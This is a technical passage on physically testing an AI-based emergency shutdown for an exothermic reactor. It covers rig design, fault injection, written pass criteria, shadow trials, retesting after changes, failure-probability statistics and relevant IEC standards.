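A rig for the example reactor could hold 100 kg of water in an insulated tank with a cooling jacket. Heating the water at 2 °C a minute, the reactor's fastest rate, takes about 14 kW, so a 20 kW heater would leave some room for losses. The thermometers, feed valve and controller should be the same types as the plant's. The AI system receives the signals it would receive in service. A separate reference thermometer records the true temperature, and neither the AI system nor the ordinary controller can read it. An independent thermostat cuts the heater at 98 °C, so the worst result of a complete control failure is a tank of hot water.

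The testers inject these faults, first singly and then together:

| Fault | How testers produce it | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss of cooling | Switch off the coolant pump | From 76, 80 and 88 °C |
| Slow loss of cooling | Gradually close a valve in the coolant line | Over ten minutes, one hour and eight hours |
| Biased temperature sensor | Pull the thermometer partly out of its pocket, so that the air cools it | 3 and 6 °C too low |
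| Delayed data | Hold each reading in a buffer | 30, 60 and 90 seconds |

The tests include slow losses of cooling because the ordinary controller masks them until the cooling valve is fully open. A detector that looks for a sudden change may miss them entirely.

Before the first run, someone outside the development team should set the pass criteria in writing. Suppose the valve takes a minute to close after the AI system's command, and the reaction takes another 30 seconds to fade. At the fastest heating rate, the temperature rises 3 °C more during those 90 seconds.

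| Measure | Definition | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Missed shutdowns | Runs in which the true temperature reaches 95 °C | None |
| Time to act | From the start of the fault to the command | Command given by a true 90 °C |
| Remaining margin | 95 °C minus the highest true temperature | At least 2 °C |
| False trips | Commands without a loss of cooling or a dangerous temperature | None in 200 hours of varied normal running |

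The margin of 2 °C allows for errors in the rig. *Graph Neural ODE Digital Twins for Control-Oriented Reactor Thermal-Hydraulic Forecasting* (2026) describes an electrically heated rig that stands in for a nuclear reactor. The rig's water-loop thermometers are accurate to 1 °C and its heater to 5 per cent. Errors of that size could make the peak look a little over 1 °C lower than it would be in the reactor. Without a written criterion, a developer could argue that a peak of 94 °C was a pass because it stayed below the limit.

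Time to act is the hardest criterion to meet at the top of the reactor's operating range. At the fastest heating rate, the reactor goes from 88 °C to 90 °C in one minute. A detector that needs a minute of data to recognise a cooling failure would leave no time to respond, so the owner might have to lower the reactor's permitted temperature.

Testers should spend much of their time on combined faults. Suppose the AI shutdown in effect acts when its temperature reading reaches 87 °C, and the coolant pump fails at the fastest heating rate.

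| Added fault | True temperature at the command | Peak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 °C | 90 °C | Pass |
| Sensor reads 3 °C too low | 90 °C | 93 °C | Pass |
| Data are 90 seconds old | 90 °C | 93 °C | Pass |
| Both | 93 °C | 96 °C | Missed shutdown |

A team that tested each fault separately would have approved this shutdown.

### Running without authority

After the rig tests, the AI system runs at the plant alongside the existing barrier. It reads live data and records when it would have closed the feed valve, but is not connected to the valve. This stage shows how the AI system handles real noise, start-ups and network delays. It provides very little evidence about detection, because a reactor that loses its cooling once in ten years on average has only a 2.5 per cent chance of doing so in a three-month trial.

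The trial measures the false trip rate only roughly. If none occur in three months, the true rate could still be as high as 12 a year at 95 per cent confidence. An owner who can't tolerate more than one a year needs about three years of trial without a false trip, or a good explanation of why the rig results support that rate.

A plant owner who intends to use AI as the only barrier has no existing barrier to run it alongside. The owner would have to install one for the trial, perhaps a conventional trip set at 90 °C. After paying for a trip that works, the owner would need a strong reason to remove it.

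Before the AI system gets authority, the complete shutdown also needs testing on site, with the real valve and no reactants in the vessel. TR 5469 recommends repeating a stopping test like this several times and checking statistically that the results stay within a fixed limit, because a valve that closes in 50 seconds in one test may take 70 in the next.

### After a change

Physical test results apply only to the model, sensors and process tested. The IET states that under conventional standards any change to a safety-related system requires an impact assessment and renewed checks before the system returns to service. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-driven robots, likewise treats new model weights as candidates that need validation before release.

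How much to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained model | All stages, with a fresh search for failures |
| New thermometer, or a new position for the old one | Real-sensor and rig tests, and part of the trial without authority |
| New recipe or feedstock | All stages, after updating the reaction formula |
| Faster network or processor | Timing and delayed-data tests |

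A retrained model may pass a replay of old failures and still have the weakness that caused them, because developers often add those cases to the training data. Testers should therefore keep some failures secret from the developers and design new attacks against the new model. They should also test defences such as image compression against attacks designed to survive them, as TR 5469 recommends.

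### What a failure proves, and what a pass proves

One reproducible failure refutes a claim that the shutdown works throughout its envelope. The failure needs to be reproducible because a stuck heater or a badly placed reference thermometer can look like a failure of the AI system. The claim is still false if the shutdown fails in only some runs at the same settings, such as three out of ten.

A claimed failure rate is harder to refute this way. If a biased sensor and delayed data occur together in one of every 500 cooling failures, the combination adds 0.002 to the PFD, and a shutdown with few other faults could still meet its target of 0.01. But an attacker could produce the combination at will, so the owner should fix the weakness anyway or add a barrier that doesn't share it.

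An adversarial test that finds no failures does not give a failure rate for service, because testers deliberately choose hard cases and nobody knows how often such cases arise in use. It shows only that a particular team, with a certain amount of time and knowledge of the model, did not find a failure. The result is stronger evidence if the team had full access to the model and had found serious faults in earlier versions. Readers need these details about the team and its work to judge a result such as "no failures in 180 attacks".

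To support a claimed probability of failure on demand (PFD), the testers need a second set of runs with faults drawn at random in realistic proportions. A PFD of 0.01 requires 299 of these runs without a failure, and the testers should never count successful adversarial runs toward the 299. Both sets of runs together are still only part of the case for safety, because according to the IET, conventional practice requires design analysis as well as testing for safety-related computer systems.

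### Standards that demand interference

Few published industrial standards appear to require deliberate physical interference, and the clearest examples cover conventional sensing. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2022) applies to a camera that watches a fixed pattern, such as a chequerboard, and stops a machine when something blocks its view of the pattern. The manufacturer must supply test objects that represent fingers, arms, legs or a whole body, and must consider objects that blend into the pattern. It must consider at least a black surface, a white one and a reflective one like the strips on safety clothing. The device must detect objects that stand still or move at up to 1.6 metres a second. In one endurance test, an object stays for 96 hours where it contrasts least with the background.

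Other tests imitate dirt, damage and tampering. If covering the lens or moving the pattern would otherwise leave people unprotected, the device must signal within five seconds. If a single fault is harmless in normal conditions but disables detection in difficult ones, the specification counts the fault and those conditions together as one fault, which the device must handle. The reactor's combined tests follow the same logic.

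However, the specification excludes complex classification of the detected object, so it does not cover a neural network that distinguishes people from vehicles. Another specification for camera-based devices (IEC, 2015) lists tests for light, dirt, manual interference and blocked views, and IEC (2025) includes test objects and intrusion tests for laser scanners. None of these documents gives a protocol for attacking a particular trained model. TR 5469 discusses printed stickers that mislead models but sets no requirements, and its successor is unfinished. For now, a buyer who wants such tests has to write them into the contract.

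### Cost and danger

The reactor tests would take about 40 days, which is modest, but owners may still object that physical tests are expensive. Gao and colleagues point out that real attempts use up time, equipment and human effort, and that a failure can damage things. The 40-day estimate assumes two hours a run, because the Imperial College rig took about 110 minutes to settle after a 2 °C change of target. Running 60 hard cases three times each would take 15 days around the clock, and the 299 random runs another 25. The rig itself need not cost much, since *The use of a partially simulated exothermic reactor* calls its own version simple and relatively cheap.

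The objection is much stronger when the AI is the only barrier. Supporting a PFD of 0.0001 takes roughly 30,000 random runs, which would keep one rig busy for almost seven years. Owners could move most runs into simulation, but they would then rely on the simulation's accuracy. Keeping the relief valve is usually cheaper, because it lowers the number of runs a hundredfold.

The danger of physical tests is mostly a reason to use substitutes. Nobody should disable a working reactor's cooling to check whether a neural network detects the fault, or send a person towards a moving robot arm in clothing designed to hide them. Testers can replace the reaction with hot water and the person with a dummy. Substitutes can't reproduce some effects, such as gas that forms only in the real mixture. An owner who can't reproduce such an effect safely has no physical evidence that the AI system can handle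 it, and should either exclude those conditions from the safety claim or provide another barrier for them.
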